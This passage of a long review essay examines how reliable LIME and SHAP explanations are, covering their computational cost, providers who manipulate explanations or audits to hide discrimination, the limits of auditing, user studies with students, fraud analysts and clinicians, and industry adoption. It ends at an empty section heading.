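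*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This could be worthwhile if it makes the models simpler. But it doesn't help explain an existing model as it is, and the methods could still agree on an explanation that is unfaithful to the model.

### What the repairs cost

The most direct way to reduce seed noise is to draw more samples. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many runs of the model. Each explanation for the ten-feature borrowers already takes 102,400 runs (1,024 feature combinations times 100 background people), and using 1,000 background people would raise that to about a million. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once, and five days to do it five times.

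Choosing the sample more carefully requires less computation. A method called "compress then explain" picks background people who together resemble the full data. It reduced disagreement about the borrowers' top feature from 42.9% to 32.0% of comparisons, so most of the disagreement remained. Better ways of sampling feature combinations can't help here because the calculation already covers every combination.

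Another common shortcut replaces the background with a small set of cluster averages. Reruns then agree with each other much better, but their answer differs from the one the full background gives. For a decision tree trained on the borrowers, 89% of the top-three lists differed from the full-background list by more than the reference level, compared with 6% for plain random samples. Averaging can also create people who could not exist. Patel avoided the shortcut because averaging the occupation codes would have produced values that match no occupation.

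For LIME, reducing the number of features can improve agreement more than adding samples. Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of altered copies from 100 to 8,000, and pages divided into a few sensible regions reached high agreement with far fewer copies than pages divided into many. Using fewer regions requires no extra queries, but someone has to know which regions are sensible, and a large region can hide a small shortcut.

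Khadka and colleagues compared LIME with several variants that choose the copies of the input differently. GLIME builds the distance weights into the sampling. CALIME generates copies that respect causal relations between features. ABLE, their own method, searches for pairs of points just on either side of the model's decision boundary and fits its line to them. They measured stability as the overlap between the top five features before and after a small random change to the input.

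| Method | Average fit ($R^2$) | Average stability | Seconds per explanation, simplest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.11 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.15 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 | 52 |
| ABLE, fastest version with gradients | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.12 |
| ABLE, without gradients | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1 |

GLIME is a modest improvement that requires almost no extra computation. Each method's fit is measured in its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's is small, which makes it easier to fit with a line, so ABLE's apparently much larger gain in fit is not directly comparable. The stability figures are more comparable, and ABLE is only slightly better than GLIME on those. Khadka and colleagues say that the fast version of ABLE needs only 300 queries, against the 5,000 that LIME typically uses. However, it uses the model's gradients to find its points, so it is a white-box method.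 The version that needs only outputs took about 20 times as long as LIME.

A user can also accept the noise and report it. Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP attach an interval to each score, although Hwang and colleagues note that this approach hasn't been evaluated for disagreement between rankings. They recommend running the explanation several times and describing the spread, including how often the top features change. Five runs take five times as much computation, and they may show only that several features are too close to rank. The spread measures only variation between runs. For the two lenders, an exact SHAP calculation would give an interval of zero width, but the applicant still couldn't tell whether to save more.

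## Explanations from parties with a reason to mislead

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, and a regulator may use it to look for discrimination, so the bank would prefer an explanation that nobody can contest. The bank also controls the model, the data and often the explanation software. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call such settings adversarial and contrast them with cooperative ones such as debugging, where everyone wants the most useful explanation.

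A regulator can be misled even if it runs LIME or SHAP on a bank's model itself instead of accepting the bank's explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They took models that decided by race or sex alone and disguised them so that their explanations looked harmless. On the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 defendants in Florida, the disguise removed race from the top rank in every LIME explanation tested and in 84% of SHAP explanations. In a second version of the test, the figure for SHAP was 67%. On German credit data, sex lost the top rank in 91% of LIME explanations and 85% of SHAP explanations. Later studies have also produced harmless-looking SHAP explanations of models that rely on protected characteristics.

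Both methods can be fooled because their explanations depend partly on the model's outputs for off-distribution inputs, which resemble no real defendant or applicant. The COMPAS model disguised to fool SHAP agreed with the original on only 91% of real defendants, compared with 100% for the one disguised to fool LIME.

The experiment shows that a clean LIME or SHAP explanation isn't proof that a model is fair, but its models were an extreme case that simple statistics would have exposed. The experiment's COMPAS model labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else, so a table of its decisions by race would have revealed the rule.

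### Choosing among defensible explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that a provider can influence an explanation without tampering with anything. Someone has to choose the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data, and each choice has several reasonable options. In the first loan example, comparing the successful applicant with a rejected one who also had a high income changed income's SHAP value from 2/3 to 0. A bank could defend either baseline, so it could choose the one that gave the answer it preferred.

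Their experiments show how much room this leaves to mislead. On a diabetes data set, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, each a set of changes to the person's features that would have altered the decision. On a breast-cancer data set, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

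An examiner with the source code and training data can check that the bank ran the software correctly, but she can't show that the bank chose the wrong explanation, because there is no agreed correct one. A regulator could remove much of the bank's discretion by prescribing the method, the settings and the baseline, and Bordt and colleagues accept that good defaults exist for some settings, but the bank would still choose the model.

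*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a feature's SHAP ranking depends on the choice of model. For each of 23 data sets, the researchers trained a standard random forest and used SHAP to identify its most important feature. They then let an automated tool train other models for an hour, and kept those that were more accurate than the forest. On about a third of the data sets, the forest's top feature stayed in the top three in all of these models, while on a similar share it dropped out of the top three in almost all of them.

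The difference depends largely on whether other features can substitute for a given one, as it did when retraining reordered income and the debt ratio. In a simulation, a feature with no substitute kept its role. An auditor should therefore be most suspicious of a low score for a protected characteristic when other features could stand in for it. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has exploited this freedom in practice.

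### What an auditor can check

Suppose that refused applicants pool their records, or that a regulator collects decisions and explanations from a bank without being able to query the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out what such an auditor could verify. They treat an explanation of the decision about applicant $x$ as a region $R_x$ around the applicant and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ inside it. For example, the bank might say that it refuses everyone who earns under 30,000 and has a past default. The error of the explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

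$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr].$$

To estimate this error, the auditor needs records of other people in the region. If one applicant in 50 earns under 30,000 and has a past default, 5,000 records will include about 100 such people. If the explanation covers only one applicant in a million, finding 100 takes about 100 million records.

The auditor tries to estimate what share of the explanations have an error above some threshold. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that combining weak evidence from many small regions doesn't work in general. If $\lambda$ is the smallest share of people that any explanation covers, the number of records the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With far fewer records, every auditing procedure has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also proved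 that an audit succeeds when the regions are large enough for the number of records.

The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example they constructed, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation within a ball is either wrong for at least a sixth of the data it covers, or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features that is about one point in 20,000, and with twenty it is about one in 1.2 billion. Real data may be easier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think rules such as the bank's can be audited on tables with few features, but explanations of images, including LIME's, usually can't.

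An explanation could pass the audit and still be misleading. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from one postal district, but tells a refused applicant that it refuses everyone in the district who earns under 30,000. No matter how many records an auditor checks, they will all be consistent with this explanation, although income had nothing to do with the refusal.

SHAP falls outside this framework because a list of SHAP values doesn't specify a region or a rule that an auditor could test. An auditor can check that the values add up correctly, but useless values also pass that check.

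Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can query the model no longer needs the bank's explanations, since she can test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing error rates between groups. Direct testing is a good way to detect discrimination and would have worked on the COMPAS models, but it is less help to an applicant who wants to know why they were refused.

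Direct tests are also reliable only if the auditor is testing the model that customers face. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a platform that shows auditors a compliant model but uses a discriminatory one in production. They call this fairwashing, a term that other researchers use for explanations that make a model look fairer than it is. In their method, the auditor must find an independent data source, which can be imperfect, and compare some of the platform's answers with it. On census data, they detected the deception 70% of the time by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries.

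### Withheld explanations

A provider can also compute several valid explanations and disclose the most convenient one. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a woman whose loan application fails. The lender tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. It doesn't tell her that she would also have succeeded if she were a man, with nothing else changed. The lender had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have given her the second one.

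They tested on census data whether an auditor with the provider's code and stated preference could detect such choices. In one case, the provider's stated preference was for explanations with the fewest changes, but it avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The explanations for the first ten people were all consistent with the stated preference, but eight of the first 100 were worse than an available alternative. If 8% of explanations are inconsistent, a random sample of ten people has about a 43% chance of including none of them ($0.92^{10}$), and a sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

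A larger sample doesn't help if the provider chose its stated preference after looking at the explanations. Many preferences are reasonable, and one of them may justify the explanation the provider already wanted to give. For this reason, Hinns and colleagues trust standard, reproducible procedures more than attempts to detect selection afterwards. That seems right, as long as the provider has to commit to the procedure before seeing any results.

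### Defences and how far researchers have tested them

Some defences look for signs that a model behaves differently when it is being examined. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare a model's outputs for an explanation method's queries with its decisions about the most similar real people. If the two are much less consistent than expected, the auditor has reason to suspect that the model was built to mislead the explanation method, and can discard the suspicious queries and recompute the explanation from the rest.

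They tested this on three data sets, with five disguised and three undisguised models for each explanation method. A suitable threshold separated the two groups perfectly. For SHAP, no undisguised model scored above 0.00 and no disguised model scored below 0.12. For LIME, the highest undisguised score was only 0.01 below the lowest disguised score (0.11 against 0.12), so an auditor who had to set the threshold without knowing which models were disguised could easily get it wrong.

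Recomputing the explanations largely reversed the effect of the disguise. In one COMPAS test, the rank correlation between LIME's scores and the features the model used was 0.31 without a disguise, 0.10 with one, and 0.31 again after recomputing. The defence needs realistic reference data, though a tenth of the COMPAS data worked nearly as well as all of it. It also needs more than 1,000 altered copies of each person's data to give a steady result. The tests used simple rule-based models with one type of disguise, and none of the models was designed to evade the defence.

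Other defences try to make the queries more realistic. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, describes versions of LIME and SHAP that generate more plausible values for the removed features. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that one such version of LIME needs experts to write constraints by hand, and that it is unclear whether one such version of SHAP keeps SHAP's usual properties. More realistic replacement values also bring SHAP closer to its conditional definition, which could make an honest lender appear to use a protected characteristic that its model ignores.

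Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly the same results as Slack and colleagues. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping to combine the strengths of the two methods. The combined score still identified race when the disguise was weak, and got worse only gradually as the disguises improved. But each disguise targeted either LIME or SHAP, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the combined score against a model built to fool it. They also say they don't know how well it explains ordinary models. The formula gives some reason for doubt, because the product is zero whenever either score is zero, and two negative scores produce a positive one.

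Auditors cannot rely on exposing a misleading explanation by testing it on new people. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that explanations that made unfair models look fair still matched the models' predictions well for people whose data had not been used to create the explanations. The paper suggests that auditors might detect such explanations by their poor fit for some subgroups, but presents this only as a hypothesis.

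### Failures that need no dishonesty

Disguised models, separate models for auditors and deliberately withheld explanations all require a dishonest provider, but the other problems can affect an honest one. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained models on US census data and found that grouping age into bands moved it by up to 20 places in the SHAP ranking for some people. Merging two racial categories could bring the importance of race close to zero.

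Part of this change is real, because they retrained the model each time on the coarser data. But an auditor who sees a low score for race can't tell whether the model makes little use of race, the categories happen to hide its effect, or someone chose the categories to hide it. The same team showed that someone could exploit this sensitivity, and that at least 88% of the resulting explanations would still pass a check that the scores added up to the right decision. They recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model.

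An unusual explanation is weak evidence of dishonesty. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with the raw data could train many reasonable models and see where the reported SHAP score falls among theirs. An extreme score would justify questions, but an analyst who trained one model in good faith could also have obtained it. Honest providers also have no way to prove that they didn't select a convenient explanation.

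Developers who examine their own models know that nobody has disguised the model, and they can try several baselines, look at the internals and test a suspicion by changing the data. If LIME shows that a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting", for example, the developer can delete the message headers, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy falls. Bordt and colleagues therefore regard explanation methods as useful for debugging and scientific discovery. The explanation only has to suggest something worth testing, so a misleading one mostly wastes the developer's time.

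This doesn't apply to a company that buys a model from a vendor, which is in much the same position as the regulator. Developers can also mislead themselves. A developer who tries several models and stops at the first whose SHAP scores look sensible has selected an explanation, even if they didn't mean to. Choosing the model and the baseline before looking at the scores prevents this and leaves a record that an outsider can check.

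## Experiments with people who use the explanations

An explanation can match a model closely without helping the person who reads it, so researchers also have to test explanations on people. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for LIME, and Lundberg and Lee ran two smaller tests for SHAP.

### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and it learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light patch at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be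 using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

This is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The flaw was also unusually easy to find. Anyone can see snow and knows it isn't part of a wolf, and the ten pictures included both mistakes it causes. Nearly half the students had suspected snow before they saw any explanation.

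The second experiment compared two classifiers of the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original posts, and the other on a version without many of the words that would be useless elsewhere. The classifier trained on the original posts was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at explanations of six posts and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They chose well with LIME, and nearly as well with a simpler procedure that removes the most influential words one at a time. Everyone saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen without them.

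In the third experiment, Mechanical Turk workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ribeiro and colleagues started with ten people and retrained the classifier separately with each person's deletions. They showed each new classifier to five more people, then did the same with the resulting 50 classifiers, which produced 250. A chain of three people took less than 11 minutes in total, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages. None of the workers were experts in machine learning or knew that the web pages existed.

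This is the most useful of the three results because it measured whether the model improved rather than whether people said they trusted it. But it also lacked a comparison with a simpler aid. A list of the words most strongly associated with each class would probably have exposed header words such as "Posting" too. The same paper reports that LIME helped "users" decide which predictions to trust, but those users were computer programs that had been given the bad features in advance.

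Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. The participants then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Another 52 people divided $5 among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly. The men's pay depended on the best result among them. SHAP gives the two symptoms 1 each and the three men $3, $2 and nothing. People's most common answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a white-box method for neural networks.

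These people already knew how the model worked, so the test shows that SHAP's division of credit seems natural, not that anyone can learn about a model from it. For example, someone who knew only that the fever contributed +1 to the sickness score would expect the score to fall if the fever went away, but it would rise from 2 to 5.

### Predicting what a model will do

Later experiments measured three outcomes that the early ones had partly mixed together. The first was whether people understood the model well enough to predict what it would do. The second was whether they relied on it appropriately, following it when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. The third was whether they made better decisions with the explanations than with the prediction alone.

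*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested how well 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics understood two neural networks. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. In one kind of test, the students studied examples and then predicted the network's output for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input and the network's prediction, then predicted its output for an altered version. They answered once without explanations and once after seeing them. The researchers balanced the questions so that students couldn't do well by guessing the true answer instead of the network's.

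On the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of about 71% (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points). On the film reviews, it raised accuracy by only one point from about 63% (interval −9 to +11). When the two tests were combined, four other kinds of explanation produced no clear improvement on either type of data, though one based on similar training examples helped students predict the effect of alterations.

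The students saw the network's predictions in both rounds, so the gain on census data didn't come just from seeing them. They did answer the same questions twice, and there was no control group that did so without getting explanations in between. Practice probably doesn't explain the gain, because a combination of four explanation methods, including LIME, raised accuracy on the census data by only 0.3 points. But that result also makes LIME's gain look less secure. Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons of this kind, and a strict correction for that number would require a p-value below 0.005, while LIME's was 0.014.

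One of their examples suggests why LIME was less helpful with text. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It switched to negative when "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human". LIME had given all three replaced words very small weights, so its explanation gave students no reason to expect a change. LIME computes these weights by deleting words, and deleting "human" is quite different from replacing it with "devoid".

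The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating on both types of data, 5.4 for census records and 4.8 for reviews, although it had hardly helped with reviews. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more likely to answer correctly when they rated an explanation highly.

Other studies also suggest that the results depend on the type of data. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes research in which highlighting parts of an image didn't help people predict how a system would answer questions about it. In another study, people could use certain explanations of text to predict a model's output, but they saw only the explanations, which can reveal the prediction. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test questions for this reason.

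### Looking for unknown flaws

Someone checking a model before release usually has a harder task than the students in the husky experiment, because they don't know whether the model has a flaw or what the flaw might look like. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company inspect a model that predicted income from census data. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used an additive model with software that plots its function for each feature directly.

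On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This produced a large spike in the chart at 38, but only four people questioned it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

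Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, which shows that they hadn't ignored the charts' contents. But few of them said they were suspicious, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as those who saw the correct charts. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

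People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and with less mental effort. The two underlying models were about equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%), so choosing the more readable one didn't mean giving up accuracy on this data set. Sampling noise didn't cause the SHAP users' difficulties, since the study used a fast version of SHAP designed for decision trees. Every participant had one of the two tools, so the study can't show whether SHAP helped people find more problems than they would have found from the raw data and predictions alone.

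In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some versions of the classifier relied on a planted cue unrelated to breed, and the researchers warned some participants about possible cues. One group saw only the classifier's predictions.

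The study tested three methods other than LIME and SHAP: SmoothGrad, which uses gradients to highlight parts of an image; TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names; and influence functions, which find the training examples that most affected a prediction. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5, and people who saw any of the three kinds of explanation gave it a 3. So the explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. With a warning, only the people using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. Influence functions also lowered the rating of a sound classifier from 4 to 3 among people without a warning, so some of the caution may have been unrelated to the flaw.

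The students in the husky experiment hadn't been warned about snow either. But they were asked how the classifier told the animals apart, which encouraged them to look for a cue, and the snow was easy to see and name. In separate tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods could highlight a visible hospital tag in an X-ray but had trouble with a blurred background. The methods also often highlighted the tag when the network didn't use it, so someone who expects a particular flaw could wrongly conclude that the network has it.

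*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. But it bases this on a computed score, and a person might not notice or understand a difference between explanations that the score can detect.

### Fraud analysts

Two studies tested explanations on professionals doing their normal work. An online retailer used a random forest to score transactions for fraud risk, and human analysts reviewed the uncertain cases. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three of these analysts 1,300 past transactions, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of each transaction, then the details and the model's score, and finally the details, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP (again the version for trees) or TreeInterpreter, a white-box method for tree models.

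The analysts were right 62% of the time when they saw only the transaction details. When they also saw the score, this fell to 51%, about the same as chance. With explanations added, it was 59% for LIME, 60% for SHAP and 57% for TreeInterpreter, but the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant. At most, the explanations undid some of the harm caused by the score, since the analysts still did best with only the transaction details.

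*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real data, and analysts could pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague. The main measure was the share of possible revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions, with missed fraud costing more than a wrongly blocked customer. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features at random, and the other listed plainly irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. Each group contained 500 transactions.

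| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 |
| Transaction and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 |
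| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 |

This time the score helped analysts work much faster and more accurately, though the change in lost revenue was not significant. None of the explanations improved decisions any further, and real explanations did no better than random ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also made the analysts significantly slower.

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance here, because someone who approved every transaction would have been correct about 85% of the time. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and the largest loss of revenue.

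Explanations did affect the analysts' confidence. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. They also recognised the fake explanations as poor and reported less confidence when they saw them, but they asked a senior colleague to look at a case just as often. Asking analysts whether they liked LIME would therefore have given a misleadingly positive result.

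The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Each group had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the fall in fraud caught from 49% to 38% could be due to chance. The analysts also saw the groups in a fixed order, with SHAP before the fake explanations, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the fake ones. Still, Amarasinghe and colleagues made the comparisons needed to separate the effect of an explanation from that of a score, which many positive studies don't.

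In a study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthesiologists used past surgical records to judge a patient's risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a system that showed a predicted risk and a SHAP explanation than they did on their own. This is good evidence for the system as a whole, but no group saw the predicted risk without the explanation, so the prediction could have produced all of the improvement.

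### Clinicians

Reviews of medical studies reach different conclusions about whether explanations help doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnosis with explanations and four reported no significant change. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that, of 13 studies that measured performance, five showed an improvement, six showed no effect and two showed worse performance. Both reviews cover many kinds of explanation, so their results are not direct evidence about LIME or SHAP.

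Part of the difference probably comes from what the studies compared. The imaging studies mostly measured doctors' accuracy before and after they had help from an AI system, so the effect of the explanation can't be separated from the effect of the prediction. In one of them, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors used a system that included SmoothGrad explanations. The two studies where performance got worse instead made the comparison with doctors who had AI advice without an explanation. Counting positive studies also gives small gains the same weight as large ones. In another imaging study, which used explanations based on similar cases, the rise was from 78.8% to 80.9%.

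Results for trust are similarly mixed. In the imaging review, trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments. In the broader medical review, trust-related attitudes improved in four studies, worsened in three and stayed the same in three. Some of the declines were desirable, because doctors trusted the system less when it explained incorrect advice. Researchers who treat any increase in trust as a success would count these declines as failures.

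*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises another review, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, in which clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tended to increase trust. Explanations that were confusing or didn't suit the task had no effect or reduced trust. The paper also describes research by Wysocki and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced staff and were useful in ambiguous cases, but took extra effort and could reinforce what a clinician already believed.

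Clinicians often like SHAP. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with text from a language model increased their trust in predictions about heart rhythm, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. But the cardiologists only rated statements about the reports. The study didn't test whether they made better diagnoses or noticed when the model was wrong, and the paper says the survey isn't clinical validation.

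In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other staff praised SHAP's charts as quick to read. One participant admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was, and another approved of a chart because the blood test they expected came first. Agreement with medical knowledge is some evidence that a model is sensible, but a doctor who judges explanations this way may accept a wrong prediction because its explanation looks familiar. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* warns that a persuasive explanation can create unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong.

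### When more trust cancels itself out

People who use AI advice can reject good advice, or they can give up a correct judgement of their own because the AI disagrees. An explanation that only makes the AI more convincing will reduce the first mistake and increase the second.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanation interfaces, including a conversational assistant. Participants who trusted the system more, or found its explanations more useful, were more likely to accept good advice but less likely to stick to their own correct answers. These effects cancelled out, so neither trust nor perceived usefulness was significantly related to overall performance. Feeling that they understood the system better also partly explained why people relied on it too much.

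Participants who scored higher on an objective test of how well they understood the features relied on the AI more and also made better decisions. This is only a correlation, and people who are good at the task may also be better at reading explanations. To test whether explanations cause the improvement, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the prediction with or without the explanation. They would also have to include enough wrong predictions to show whether people can tell when to overrule the model.

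## How the methods are used in companies, research and law

The best official figures on adoption come from British finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms that answered, 75% already used AI. Among those users, 81% had some way of explaining their models and 64% used SHAP. Only general rankings of feature importance were more popular, at 72%. The regulators have since carried out a fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026).

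The 64% is a share of firms, so it doesn't show how many models or decisions SHAP explains. Some of these firms may not use a model-agnostic version of SHAP. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in the survey, at 32% of all AI uses, and firms can explain these models with the white-box version of SHAP for decision trees. But a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, and a firm that can't see inside a supplier's model has more reason to use a method that needs only inputs and outputs.

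### Who reads the explanations

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations to find out who looks at the results of explanation methods. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used them, and most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice. The sample was not random, and the interviews are now seven years old.

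Shapley values were the most common kind of explanation. The readers were mostly the engineers who had built the model, followed by specialists such as loan officers and content moderators. Customers rarely saw the explanations. The data scientists without such tools wanted them for similar purposes: to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, notice when incoming data changed, and pass internal audits. Some also wanted to give customers reasons for decisions.

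One company in the study helped financial institutions explain credit models. Before a launch, the institution's risk analysts read the Shapley values to check that the model used the features a person would use. Customer support staff could also use the values, which the company turned into percentages, as in "55% of the decision was decided by your age". These percentages are easy to misread. The applicant in the first loan example would be told that the guarantor decided 17% of the outcome, although losing the guarantor would not have changed it.

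The company had also tried LIME and found that its explanations didn't fit human intuition. LIME's sampling noise may well have been part of the problem, but intuition is a poor test of an explanation, because a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something odd should look odd. According to Bhatt and colleagues, organisations generally, if implicitly, treated experts' judgement as the correct answer, and some had experts vet explanations before anyone else saw them. An analyst learns more from an unexpected feature, which is worth investigating, than from a list of expected ones, because a method that tends to produce plausible lists would also pass the experts' check.

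Formal checks can also be weak. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployed uses. In the three where specialists rather than engineers read the scores, the organisation judged the scores by completeness, a test that even useless SHAP values pass.

### Faults that explanations have found

The evidence that explanations help is stronger when engineers use them to look for faults. At one company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed, engineers used heatmaps to examine models that recognised drivers' facial expressions. The heatmaps showed that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The company couldn't do this at scale, since someone had to look at each video's heatmaps, and averaging them over 100 million frames produced nothing meaningful.

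Lundberg and colleagues (2020) give a clearer example with tabular data in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. They simulated a hospital's use of a model that predicted how long procedures would take, used SHAP to divide the model's error among its features, and plotted each feature's share over time. To test the plots, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was hard to see in the model's overall error but obvious in the plot for one of the rooms. The plots also revealed a real fault, a temporary problem in the hospital's electronic records that had corrupted a feature about general anaesthesia.

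Explanations have also exposed leaks, where a feature gives away the answer for reasons that won't hold when the model is used. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe research by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee on neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Maps of the important pixels highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, so these details revealed the source and therefore the diagnosis. Swapping markers between positive and negative images changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

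The last two cases are real successes because the explanation led people to a fault that they could confirm without it, by checking the records system or swapping the markers. They are weaker evidence for model-agnostic methods, because the hospital case used SHAP's version for trees and the heatmaps of faces came from gradients. The best example for LIME is still the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting". Published successes also don't show how often people look at explanations and miss a fault, as the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues mostly did.

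### From the model to the world

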